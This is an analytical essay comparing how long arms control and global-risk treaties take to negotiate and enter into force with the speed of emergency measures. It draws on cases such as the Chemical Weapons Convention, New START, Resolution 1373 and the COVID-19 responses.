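# Why treaties on arms control and global risks take longer than responses to crises

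## What is being compared, and when does the clock start?

Arms control treaties are written agreements between states, binding under international law, that limit or ban weapons. States also use treaties against other shared dangers, such as damage to the atmosphere. These treaties usually take years to negotiate and more years to enter into force, while the same governments can act within days in an emergency. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they hold, entered into force on 29 April 1997, about 29 years after diplomats in Geneva first put the subject on their agenda. But Syria joined the convention on 14 September 2013, less than four weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, and promised to apply it at once.

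Both dates come from the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons*, the official register of who has signed and joined. Syria's step was a crisis response, an action that governments or international bodies take within days or weeks of an emergency to limit its harm. It was quick partly because the text already existed, so Syria had nothing to negotiate with the other members. Syria also applied the convention provisionally, which let it skip the thirty-day wait that new members normally face. Joining quickly did not ensure compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists Syria as a case of non-compliance that ended with the suspension of some of its rights under the treaty.

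### The stages of a treaty

A treaty starts as a proposal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but left states free to make and store it, and some forty of them reserved a right to retaliate in kind. A wider ban was proposed at the League of Nations in the 1930s but lapsed. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide produced by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, around 1990 while the talks were still going on, begins its account in 1968, when the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, placed chemical and biological weapons on its provisional agenda. Draft treaties followed from the Soviet bloc in 1972, Japan in 1974 and Britain in 1976, but until 1980 the Geneva body discussed the matter only in plenary meetings.

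The talks lacked a mandate, the formal decision by which a forum instructs a group of delegates to negotiate. The first working group, set up in March 1980, was asked only to "define, through substantive examination, issues to be dealt with", as quoted in *Genesis and Historical Development* by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1984 the forum, renamed the Conference on Disarmament that year, told a new committee to work out the whole convention "except for its final drafting". Most delegations read that exception as a lack of commitment and wanted it removed, but the United States, in particular, refused and gave no public reason. The Conference did not adopt the mandate under which the committee finished until 21 January 1992, when it called for final agreement within the year.

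During the talks, delegates kept a "rolling text", a joint draft that they updated every session, with disputed passages in brackets and objections in footnotes. Its structure dated from 1984 and was based on an American draft. The final stage was faster. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists 32 meetings between 24 January and 26 August. On 18 May the German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, presented a paper that combined the uncontroversial parts of the rolling text with proposed solutions for everything still in dispute. After two revisions, it became the final draft.

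Adoption is the formal approval of a finished text by those who negotiated it. The Conference adopted the convention on 3 September 1992, and the UN General Assembly then commended it to states. (Even here the official papers differ: the UN register has the Assembly voting on 30 November, while the OPCW's *Status of the Convention* (1997), from the body that now runs the inspections, has 16 December.)

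A state that signs a treaty shows support for it but is not yet bound by its terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed in the first two days, according to ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections.

Ratification, a state's final consent to the obligations, often needs a vote in the legislature and went far more slowly. Fiji ratified within a week, but the convention needed 65 ratifications, and in August 1992 the Los Angeles Times reported that getting them could take up to two years. The sixty-fifth, Hungary's, arrived on 31 October 1996, three years and nine months after the convention opened for signature. The treaty then required a further wait of 180 days. The United States ratified four days before that wait ended, and Russia did so only in November 1997, so the convention reached its threshold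 without either of the two most important owners of chemical weapons. Some treaties never enter into force, and Wasil and colleagues note that START II, an American-Russian nuclear arms treaty, is one of them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, meaning it became binding on the states that had consented to it, on 29 April 1997. Inspections began a little later because member states first had to set up the inspectorate, which they did at a conference in The Hague that May. On 1 August its inspectors began monitoring the American plants that were destroying weapons. By the end of the year they had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). Of the 87 states required to declare their weapons and chemical plants within thirty days, only 31 did so on time. The United States submitted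 a declaration in May 1997 but left out its commercial plants, because Congress had not yet passed the law that would require companies to report, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group.

The chemical weapons stocks still existed after all of these dates. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the deadline for destroying them as ten years after the treaty's entry into force, with up to five more years in exceptional cases.

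### Choosing a start

So how long did the convention take? The table gives the answer for six possible starting points and two possible ends.

| Start | Until adoption (September 1992) | Until entry into force (April 1997) |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration against gas projectiles, The Hague, July 1899 | 93 years | nearly 98 years |
| Subject placed on the Geneva agenda, 1968 | about 24 years | about 29 years |
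| First draft treaty of the Geneva talks, 1972 | about 20 years | about 25 years |
| First working group, March 1980 | 12½ years | 17 years |
| Mandate to negotiate, 1984 | about 8 years | about 13 years |
| Mandate to finish, January 1992 | 7½ months | 5¼ years |

Published accounts differ on how long the Chemical Weapons Convention took to negotiate. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years. ADST gives nearly 20, and Mexico's delegate in 1992 spoke of two decades. *Chemical weapons*, a page by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, gives 24 years, counting from 1968. None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things, so someone who reads only one account could conclude that the work took 12 years or 24.

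Which count to use depends on the question. A crisis response is timed from the event that provoked it, and the nearest equivalent here is the American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, which put chemical warfare back on the international agenda in the late 1960s. If the question is how long the world waited for a rule, the count therefore runs from 1968 to 1997. But that span includes some twelve years in which nobody had a mandate to bargain, and nearly five more in which the finished text was waiting for parliaments to approve it. The period from 1984 to 1992 is a closer measure of the bargaining itself. The seven and a half months of 1992 are the least informative number in the table, because the chairman was working from a draft built up over eight years.

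Any start date for a treaty is arguably somewhat arbitrary. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and studied ten arms control treaties. He concludes that most were decades in the making and that each is better understood as part of a continuing conversation, in which officials prepare definitions and inspection methods long before a treaty is politically possible. The chemical weapons case fits that description well. But Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for their ratifications and compliance records, so the sample leans towards treaties that worked and can't show how often the same kind of preparation failed.

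### Will and capacity

People commonly explain a slow treaty by saying that governments lacked the political will, but they infer that lack from the absence of a treaty, so the explanation only restates that governments did not agree. The political scientist Linn Hammergren complained in 1998 that political will is "never defined except by its absence". *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will*, a note for people who work on development programmes, calls its absence a convenient explanation for any policy change that failed to happen.

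Political will can explain an outcome only if it can be observed before the outcome is known. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, define it as the extent of committed support among key decision-makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. They judge commitment by observable signs, such as funding, staff time spent on analysis, and public statements that would be embarrassing to abandon. A similar definition suits treaties. Political will is decision-makers' readiness to accept the burdens of an agreement, judged by what they spend or concede and not by whether they succeed.

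That test gives a more interesting answer than the circular one when applied to the chemical weapons talks. In 1978 a special session of the UN General Assembly declared a chemical weapons treaty one of the most urgent tasks in disarmament. This was a political commitment, which is not legally binding, and it did not require any government to give anything up. The Soviet Union made real concessions. In 1982 it agreed to regular international inspection of the destruction of its stocks, which it had long resisted, and in 1987, five years before there was a treaty, it accepted most of what Western states wanted from inspections. The American record is harder to interpret, because the United States defended the phrase about final drafting but also supplied the draft on which everyone else built. It also began producing a new type of chemical munition in 1987 before agreeing to give the programme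 up. An observer who judged only by results would have to call every government unwilling until 1991 and willing in 1992.

Institutional capacity is a separate factor. It consists of the standing forums, staff, expertise, draft texts and inspection methods available before talks begin. By 1992 the chemical weapons negotiators had much of this. Finland had published volumes of laboratory methods for detecting banned agents, Switzerland and Spain had run trial inspections, and that June the Netherlands held a workshop for potential inspectors of the planned organisation. But the Conference met for only about six months of the year. UNIDIR mentions a 1989 British proposal to hold the talks all year round, which had produced no agreement when the guide was written.

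Post and colleagues count capacity as part of political will because a government can loudly back a policy that it has no means of carrying out, and an analyst who ignores capacity would give it credit for the announcement. To explain delay, however, it seems better to separate capacity from willingness. More laboratory work will not bring a treaty forward if states are unwilling to accept inspectors, but it might if they are willing and nobody knows how to inspect a chemical plant without exposing its trade secrets.

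*Understanding 'Political Will'* restricts the term "political will" to the determination of a single political actor. That definition may suit a border closure or an executive order, but it works badly for treaties, because a fully determined president can still need a senate's approval.

### Unlike acts

Crisis measures differ from treaties in several ways. A crisis measure is often a temporary act by one government, which can reverse it the next month if it turns out badly. According to NTI, an American non-profit that tracks such treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and no end date. It allows no reservations, opens private factories to foreign inspectors and requires states to destroy their weapons in a way that is essentially irreversible. Members can withdraw, and Iran announced on ratifying that it might do so if other members restricted its chemical trade or leaked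 its secrets. But a state that leaves does not get its old stockpile back, so it seems reasonable for governments to take longer over joining than over a measure they can undo.

The history of chemical weapons offers a fairer comparison, which holds more of this constant. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons altogether and would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. No emergency compelled him to act that week, and no other state had to agree. In the same statement, he promised to send the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to the Senate. The protocol needed no further negotiation with other states, but the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

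The country, the weapons and (roughly) the promise were the same, but the binding version took more than five years longer. It was delayed because the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted ratification without reservations, while the administration wanted to keep tear gas and herbicides outside the ban. Nixon could make the unilateral promise quickly because his announcement was vague about this one point of disagreement. Only later did it become clear that he had not meant to include tear gas and herbicides.

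This is a single case, and a domestic dispute over tear gas is very different from forty delegations arguing over challenge inspections. But it shows that a state can act quickly without a crisis, and that a treaty can be slow even when there is no other state to negotiate with. We still need to know how much of the gap between days and decades comes from comparing different kinds of act, and what explains the gap that remains when the acts are similar. The most useful evidence should come from the cases in between, where an emergency decision binds many states or a treaty has only two parties.

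## How long have treaties on weapons and global risks taken?

Across eight well-known agreements on weapons and global risks, formal negotiations lasted a median of 2.7 years. The six that entered into force took a median of 2.2 more years to do so. That is still hundreds of times slower than closing a border. Timelines of decades mostly include the years before anyone had agreed to negotiate.

In the table, talks begin when delegations first meet to negotiate the agreement or, if a forum is already in session, when it receives a draft treaty or a mandate. They end when the agreement is adopted or, for the two agreements between Washington and Moscow, signed. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, adoption means the UN General Assembly vote.

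| Agreement | Talks began | Adopted or signed | Entered into force | Years of talks | Further years until in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (ban on germ weapons) | July 1969 | December 1971 | March 1975 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| SALT I (American and Soviet missiles and missile defences) | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
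| Chemical Weapons Convention | February 1984 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (all nuclear test explosions) | January 1994 | September 1996 | not in force | 2.6 | 30 so far |
| New START (American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons) | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement (marine life outside national waters) | September 2018 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
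| Pandemic Agreement (preparing for and responding to pandemics) | February 2022 | May 2025 | not in force | 3.2 | 1½ so far |
| Median | | | | 2.7 | 2.2 (six in force) |

These medians describe eight agreements chosen because they are prominent and cover several kinds of danger, not a random sample of all the treaties that states have tried to make. The mean length of talks is 3.5 years, raised mainly by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Excluding the two bilateral agreements raises the median only to 3.0 years, so combining them with agreements negotiated at large conferences makes little difference. The median depends far more on the date from which the talks are counted.

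The high-seas agreement sets up a way to create protected areas in waters that no state owns, requires states to assess the environmental effects of what they do there, and provides for sharing the benefits of genetic material taken from the sea. The table lists 4.8 years of talks, but adoption came about 19 years after the UN General Assembly set up a working group on the subject in 2004. That group met from 2006 to 2015, and a preparatory committee then spent two more years on the elements of a draft.

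The 4.8 years of formal talks include a long stretch without a full session, because the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the fourth session, planned for March 2020, by two years. The fifth session ended without a deal in August 2022, and delegates settled the text only when they resumed the session early in 2023. Ratification was fairly quick for a treaty of this size. The sixtieth state ratified in September 2025, and the agreement entered into force 120 days later.

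### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution calling for such a treaty. Supporting the resolution required little of any state, and neither superpower proposed a draft treaty for almost four years. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States put a draft before the Eighteen-Nation Committee in Geneva in August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented a rival draft the following month.

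West Germany was the main obstacle. The United States had been discussing with its NATO allies a fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several nations, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give the Germans a share in nuclear weapons. According to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history by Gottemoeller, the American diplomat who later led the New START talks, the Soviet Union accepted American weapons in some NATO countries, provided that the United States kept full control of them, and in return got a treaty that kept Germany non-nuclear. Russia has since complained that these deployments violate the treaty, but Gottemoeller argues from the negotiating record that the Soviet Union consented to them.

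Once they had dealt with this problem, the two superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967 but left the article on inspections blank. Western European states already had their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and some resisted handing its work to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body in Vienna. The two superpowers completed the article in January 1968.

The states without nuclear weapons also wanted concessions in return for signing. They obtained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and an initial term of 25 years instead of a permanent commitment. The General Assembly approved the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

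The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states to enter into force. Seven weeks after the signing ceremonies in July 1968, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the American Senate put off its vote until March 1969. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 4.6 years after the first American draft. That was quick for such an important treaty, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. But many of the states most able to build one joined much later or not at all. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. China and France, which both already had the bomb in 1970, joined only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

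### New START

The shortest talks in the table produced New START, which capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. Formal talks began in May 2009, and Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, less than eleven months later.

The negotiators of New START built on the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START. Talks on START opened in June 1982, broke down for more than a year over the deployment of American missiles in Europe, and ended with a signature in July 1991. Those nine years produced the basic definitions and methods of inspection. The American and Russian governments then spent fifteen years exchanging data and receiving each other's inspectors. Some people worked on both treaties, including Gottemoeller, who was a junior State Department representative on START before she became chief American negotiator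 of New START in 2009.

The new work in New START was therefore fairly narrow. START had counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on that type, so every heavy Russian SS-18 counted as ten warheads, however many it actually carried. Under New START, each side declared what its missiles carried, and inspectors checked the objects on the front of a missile to see which were warheads. According to Gottemoeller, START had brought each side down from 12,000 deployed warheads to 6,000, and a 2002 treaty brought the number to about 2,200. New START set the limit at 1,550, a smaller cut than the two that both governments had already agreed to.

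The negotiators also had a deadline, because START and its inspections expired on 5 December 2009. They missed it by four months, and the Senate did not consent until December 2010, when it voted 71 to 26. For fourteen months, neither side had a treaty right to inspect the other's missiles, even though both wanted the new agreement and already had most of the procedures it needed. New START is evidence that a treaty can take a year when the same two parties have just had a treaty on the same subject expire. It seems wrong to infer from it that nuclear treaties in general take a year.

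### After New START

New START had a fixed life of ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The parties used the extension in February 2021, which set the treaty's final end date at 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming American hostility. On 22 September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for at least a year after the treaty expired. UNN's *The Strategic Offensive Arms Treaty between Russia and the US is expiring* (2026) reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry complained it had never received a formal answer. The offer had some support in the United States, where Gottemoeller told senators that it was a viable option, according to CBS News.

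President Trump turned the offer down. On the day the treaty expired, he posted a call for nuclear experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires*, 2026). The day before, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that true arms control was impossible without China, whose arsenal is growing fast. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, took this as confirmation that the administration would not try to keep the bilateral limits.

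It is not entirely clear whether any informal restraint followed. On the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Neither government appears to have confirmed the deal, which would have ended in August if it began in February. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, reports that since the expiry there have been no treaties limiting the arsenals, no unofficial understandings and no talks on new agreements, for the first time since the 1970s.

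In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", because the subject needs long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Russia has an interest in blaming Washington for the delay, but the history of START supports Peskov's claim that the work takes a long time.

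Most recently, on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen. In a joint text, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This political commitment includes no date, forum or limit. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the leaders set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of starting a formal dialogue on arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, although he said the summit might lead to closer analysis of the subject sooner.

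China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement before the meeting left this condition out, which may mean China is more willing to talk, but an omission is weak evidence. The last Chinese-American talks devoted to nuclear arms control were in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

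The United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War measures that reduce the risk of a war by mistake, such as giving each other notice of missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests extending launch notices to the United States, Russia and China as a first step. More ambitiously, it suggests that each country voluntarily limit itself to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the number in New START, which China is unlikely to exceed anyway. But it also notes that China has barely any risk-reduction agreements with the United States. A treaty among the three would therefore lack most of the groundwork that made New START quick to negotiate.

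Governments knew both the 2009 and 2026 expiry dates years in advance. In 2009 the United States and Russia wanted a replacement with the same parties and the same kind of limits, and they nearly met the deadline. In 2026 the United States wanted China to join the talks, and China had shown no interest in doing so. A fixed date can hurry negotiators who already agree on what they are negotiating, but in 2026 there was no such agreement.

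### A larger sample

Eight treaties are too few to separate the effect of one cause from another. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, complained that scholars knew very little about what happens during negotiations over such agreements, because nobody had collected the data. They collected 170 agreements on several subjects and recorded how long the negotiations lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal.

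In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) used 168 agreements to test several possible influences on the length of talks, including the number of parties and the involvement of international and non-governmental organisations. The study appears to measure length from the first written proposal to signature, which leaves out ratification. By that measure, talks on the high-seas agreement would have ended in 2023 and those on the Comprehensive Test Ban in 1996.

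Negotiations on security agreements were longer when an intergovernmental organisation (a body whose members are states, such as the United Nations) made the first proposal than when another party did. On other subjects, negotiations were shorter when such an organisation proposed the agreement first.

This correlation doesn't show that a state would get an arms control treaty sooner by keeping the United Nations out of the talks. Organisations may take up the security problems that powerful states have been avoiding, and I can think of no easy way to rule that out. Part of the effect could also come from how negotiating time is measured, since an organisation may table a text long before the states that own the weapons are ready to bargain, and those idle years would count as negotiation. Outside security, some organisations draft agreements routinely. The International Labour Organization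 normally takes a new labour convention through two annual conferences, with its own staff preparing the drafts. That would shorten talks, but nuclear powers seem unlikely to let an organisation's staff draft a treaty on warheads.

### The talks that are missing

Simonelli's sample and the table are both limited because they include only negotiations that produced agreements. They leave out talks that collapsed, which have no signature date and therefore no duration to average, and talks that never began.

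Suppose ten negotiations open in the same year and a researcher reviews them twenty years later. Six have produced treaties, after 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 years. Two have collapsed and two are still going on. If the researcher studies only the six that produced treaties, the mean negotiating time is 4 years and the median is 3.5.

Including the four cases that have not produced a treaty raises the median to 6.5 years. All four have gone twenty years without one, so they rank as the slowest of the ten, and the median falls halfway between the fifth and sixth cases, which took 5 and 8 years. The mean can't be calculated exactly because nobody knows how long those four would take, but it is at least 10.4 years, which assumes that each took only twenty.

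The chance of reaching a treaty within five years is also lower when all the negotiations are counted. Five of the six treaties (83 per cent) took five years or less, but only five of the ten negotiations (50 per cent) produced a treaty in that time. Someone about to open talks, on AI or anything else, needs the second figure because they don't yet know whether their talks will produce a treaty.

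The same thing happens on a small scale in the table. The median of 2.2 years from adoption to entry into force leaves out the Comprehensive Test Ban and the Pandemic Agreement because neither is in force. If both take longer than the Biological Weapons Convention, which took 3.3 years (the test ban already has), the median for all eight treaties will be 2.9 years.

Some arms control efforts failed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The talks at the United Nations ended that December with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and, as Gottemoeller recounts, the measure did not pass. SALT II, the successor to SALT I, took more than six and a half years to negotiate and never entered into force, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing.

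Adding SALT II, which failed at the ratification stage, to the table would raise the median length of talks only from 2.7 years to 2.8. It would have a larger effect on the odds of an agreement taking effect, since three of the nine would then have no date of entry into force. A proper correction would need a list of every serious attempt, including those that governments abandoned before anyone proposed a draft. It is not obvious who would compile that list or how they would decide which attempts were serious.

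On the other hand, a list of famous treaties may make treaty-making in general look slower than it is, because it leaves out many small technical agreements that officials settle quickly and with little publicity. But those agreements rarely require a state to give up a weapon, so including them would reveal little about the ones that do.

No average currently includes cases like the successor to New START. If delegations first met in 2029 and signed a treaty in 2031, the table would show two years of talks but leave out the three years between the lapse of the old limits and the first meeting.

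## What do states do quickly in an emergency, and why then?

Governments act within days of an emergency when they can use powers they already have and when the lasting burdens fall on someone else. They did so after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, during the financial crisis of 2008, after the sarin attack in Syria in 2013 and in the first months of COVID-19. In each case, they also quarrelled for months over other measures or left the hardest part undone.

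### The financial crisis of 2008

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and banks in other countries then struggled to borrow the dollars they needed to repay their debts. Three days later the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, made another $180 billion available to foreign central banks through swap lines. In a swap, the Federal Reserve gives dollars for the same value of the foreign central bank's currency. They reverse the exchange at the same rate on an agreed date, and the foreign central bank pays interest. It lends the dollars to commercial banks in its own country and takes the loss if one of them fails to repay. By the end of October the Federal Reserve had lines with fourteen central banks, which owed it about $580 billion at the peak that December.

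A swap line is a contract between central banks, so no legislature had to vote on it. The Federal Reserve had opened its first lines of the crisis in December 2007, with the European Central Bank and the Swiss central bank, so the three-day response extended an arrangement that was already nine months old. The Federal Reserve chose its partners and turned down several other applicants. The lines expired in February 2010, and it got all its money back. In March 2020 it reopened lines with nine of the same central banks, eight days after the World Health Organization (WHO) first called COVID-19 a pandemic.

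Congress took slightly longer to act. On 20 September 2008, the Treasury asked it for $700 billion to rescue American banks. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September, share prices plunged the same day, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October.

The leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, held their first summit in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008, two months after Lehman's collapse. At a second summit, in London in April 2009, they promised $1.1 trillion of support, much of it through the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These were political commitments, and the leaders did not keep all of them. In Washington they had promised to raise no new trade barriers for a year, but by March 2009 seventeen G20 members had introduced measures restricting trade, according to the World Bank.

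One part of the response to the 2008 financial crisis required a change to a treaty. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that amended the Fund's founding agreement and gave emerging economies more say. It took effect in January 2016, more than five years later, because the United States could block it and Congress did not consent until December 2015. Largely the same governments had met in Washington within two months of Lehman Brothers' collapse, but by 2010 the panic was over, and the reform permanently moved voting power from some members to others.

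### Resolution 1373

The UN Security Council, a body of fifteen states that deals with threats to peace, passed Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) reports that the Council also set up a committee to monitor the results and asked every state to say within 90 days what it had done.

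The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* requires all states to prevent the financing of terrorist acts and to make it a crime to collect money for them. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give orders that member states must obey. Fifteen governments could therefore bind all 189 UN members at the time, and none had to ratify anything. The Council had used these powers before against particular countries, but this was apparently the first time it had used them to give every state general orders of this kind.

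The UN Security Council had existing rules to draw on. The lawyer Stefan Talmon, in a passage reposted in Get Revising's *United Nations*, notes that several provisions were almost identical to those in a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism. That treaty needed 22 ratifications and had only four when the attacks happened. The Council also called on states to join the treaty as soon as possible, and it entered into force in April 2002.

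The resolution does not define terrorism. Its sponsors wanted it to pass quickly, and disagreement over a definition had already stalled talks on a comprehensive treaty against terrorism. The General Assembly had set up a committee for that treaty in 1996, and more than twenty years later the committee still had not produced one. Leaving the definition out helped the Council to agree in seventeen days, much as vagueness about tear gas had helped Nixon in 1969. But it also let each government decide for itself whom to call a terrorist, and human rights groups have complained that some governments used the new laws against their opponents.

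The Council then used the same method for weapons. *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy* (Johnson, 2013) describes how it used Resolution 1373, and later Resolution 1540 (2004), to add to the duties in existing treaties to help keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. Neither resolution required the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, to reduce their own arsenals.

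### The first months of COVID-19

The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and advised against restrictions on travel and trade. The next day, President Trump barred most foreign nationals who had been in China in the previous two weeks from entering the country, using a power US immigration law gives the president. Other governments did much the same, and by late April the UN's tourism agency found travel restrictions in every destination it tracked.

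A president can lift a travel ban as easily as impose it, and the foreigners it keeps out have no vote. But quickly restricting travel from one country left other routes open. The United States did not restrict travel from continental Europe until mid-March 2020, when the virus was already spreading in New York, largely from European sources. Some fast measures also hurt other countries. By April, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or limited exports of masks, medicines or other supplies. Many governments had done little to prepare in February, which the independent panel that later reviewed the international response called a lost month.

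The Security Council did worse. On 23 March the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a ceasefire in every war so that medical help could reach people. The Council endorsed his appeal in Resolution 2532 on 1 July, 100 days after he made it and five months after the WHO's declaration. Its members largely agreed on a ceasefire but disagreed about whether the resolution should mention the WHO. China wanted it mentioned, while the United States refused to accept any mention of the organisation, which Trump accused of favouring China. The final version left it out. The resolution called on most warring parties to stop fighting for at least 90 days, but few did.

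### Syria's declared chemical weapons

The sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013 killed hundreds of people. The United States and Britain first discussed responding with an air strike, but on 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later President Obama said he would seek approval from Congress, which he might well not have received.

On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. American and Russian officials negotiated in Geneva for three days and on 14 September announced a plan to eliminate the weapons by the middle of 2014. The plan was a political commitment between the two governments. On 27 September, 37 days after the attack, the OPCW's 41-member executive council adopted a detailed timetable, and the Security Council made it binding on Syria with Resolution 2118.

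Inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, and by the end of that month Syria had disabled the equipment at its declared production plants. Removing the chemicals took longer. The timetable required all of them to leave the country by early February 2014, but the last of about 1,300 tonnes left by ship on 23 June.

The OPCW could start so quickly because it had sixteen years of experience with inspections and a treaty that already listed the chemicals and the methods for destroying them. The fast agreement removed a large stockpile that might otherwise have been used in the war, but the operation covered only what Syria declared and didn't disarm the country completely. Sarin killed people again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that there were more than 100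 suspected sites, several times the number Syria had declared.

### Sorting the acts

The table counts from the event that set off each response. For COVID-19 that is the WHO's declaration of 30 January 2020.

| Act | Time from the event | Legal form | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dollar swap lines (2008) | 3 days | Contracts between central banks | The Federal Reserve and each partner bank |
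| First G20 summit (2008) | 2 months | Political commitment | Leaders of the G20 |
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | 17 days | Order binding all UN members | The Security Council's fifteen members |
| American ban on travellers from China (2020) | 1 day | Presidential proclamation | The president |
| Resolution 2532 on a ceasefire (2020) | 5 months | Security Council resolution, mostly an appeal | The Security Council's fifteen members |
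| Timetable for Syria's weapons (2013) | 37 days | OPCW decision and binding Security Council resolution | The United States, Russia and Syria, then the two councils |

The travel ban was the fastest because one person could impose it under an existing law. The swap lines needed only a few decision-makers, and both sides knew when the money would come back. Both measures may have been easier to approve because they could be reversed, but fast action doesn't require this, since Resolution 1373 has no expiry date and passed in seventeen days.

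Having few decision-makers does not guarantee speed either. The Security Council had fifteen members and the same legal powers in 2001 and in 2020. In 2001 the United States was the victim, other permanent members had their own reasons to act against terrorism, and no permanent member used its veto. In 2020 two permanent members were blaming each other for the emergency, and the Council took about nine times as long as in 2001 to pass a resolution that placed fewer demands on states.

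These responses were probably fast because most of those who acted gave up little. The Federal Reserve lent money and got it back. The Council's permanent members imposed duties on everyone in 2001, but most were duties that their own laws already met or that they wanted to adopt anyway. Syria was the only government in the table that gave up a weapon, and it did so under threat of attack from a far stronger state. A disarmament treaty requires its members to permanently give up something of great value to them, which none of the others in the table did.

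These are also emergencies in which governments did something, and the features that make action fast have no bearing on whether it helps. In April 1994, two weeks after the genocide in Rwanda began, the Security Council voted unanimously to cut its peacekeeping force there to about 270 people. The Council could decide quickly because it was small and already had a mandate, but its decision made the emergency worse.

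### What voters reward

The comparison so far explains how governments can move fast in an emergency, but not why they often wait for one, even when acting earlier would have been cheaper. They may wait partly because voters reward help after a disaster and ignore work that makes the disaster less harmful.

Healy and Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), with county data from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they collected the vote share of the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending in the three years before the election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. On average, the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused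 $16.5 billion of damage.

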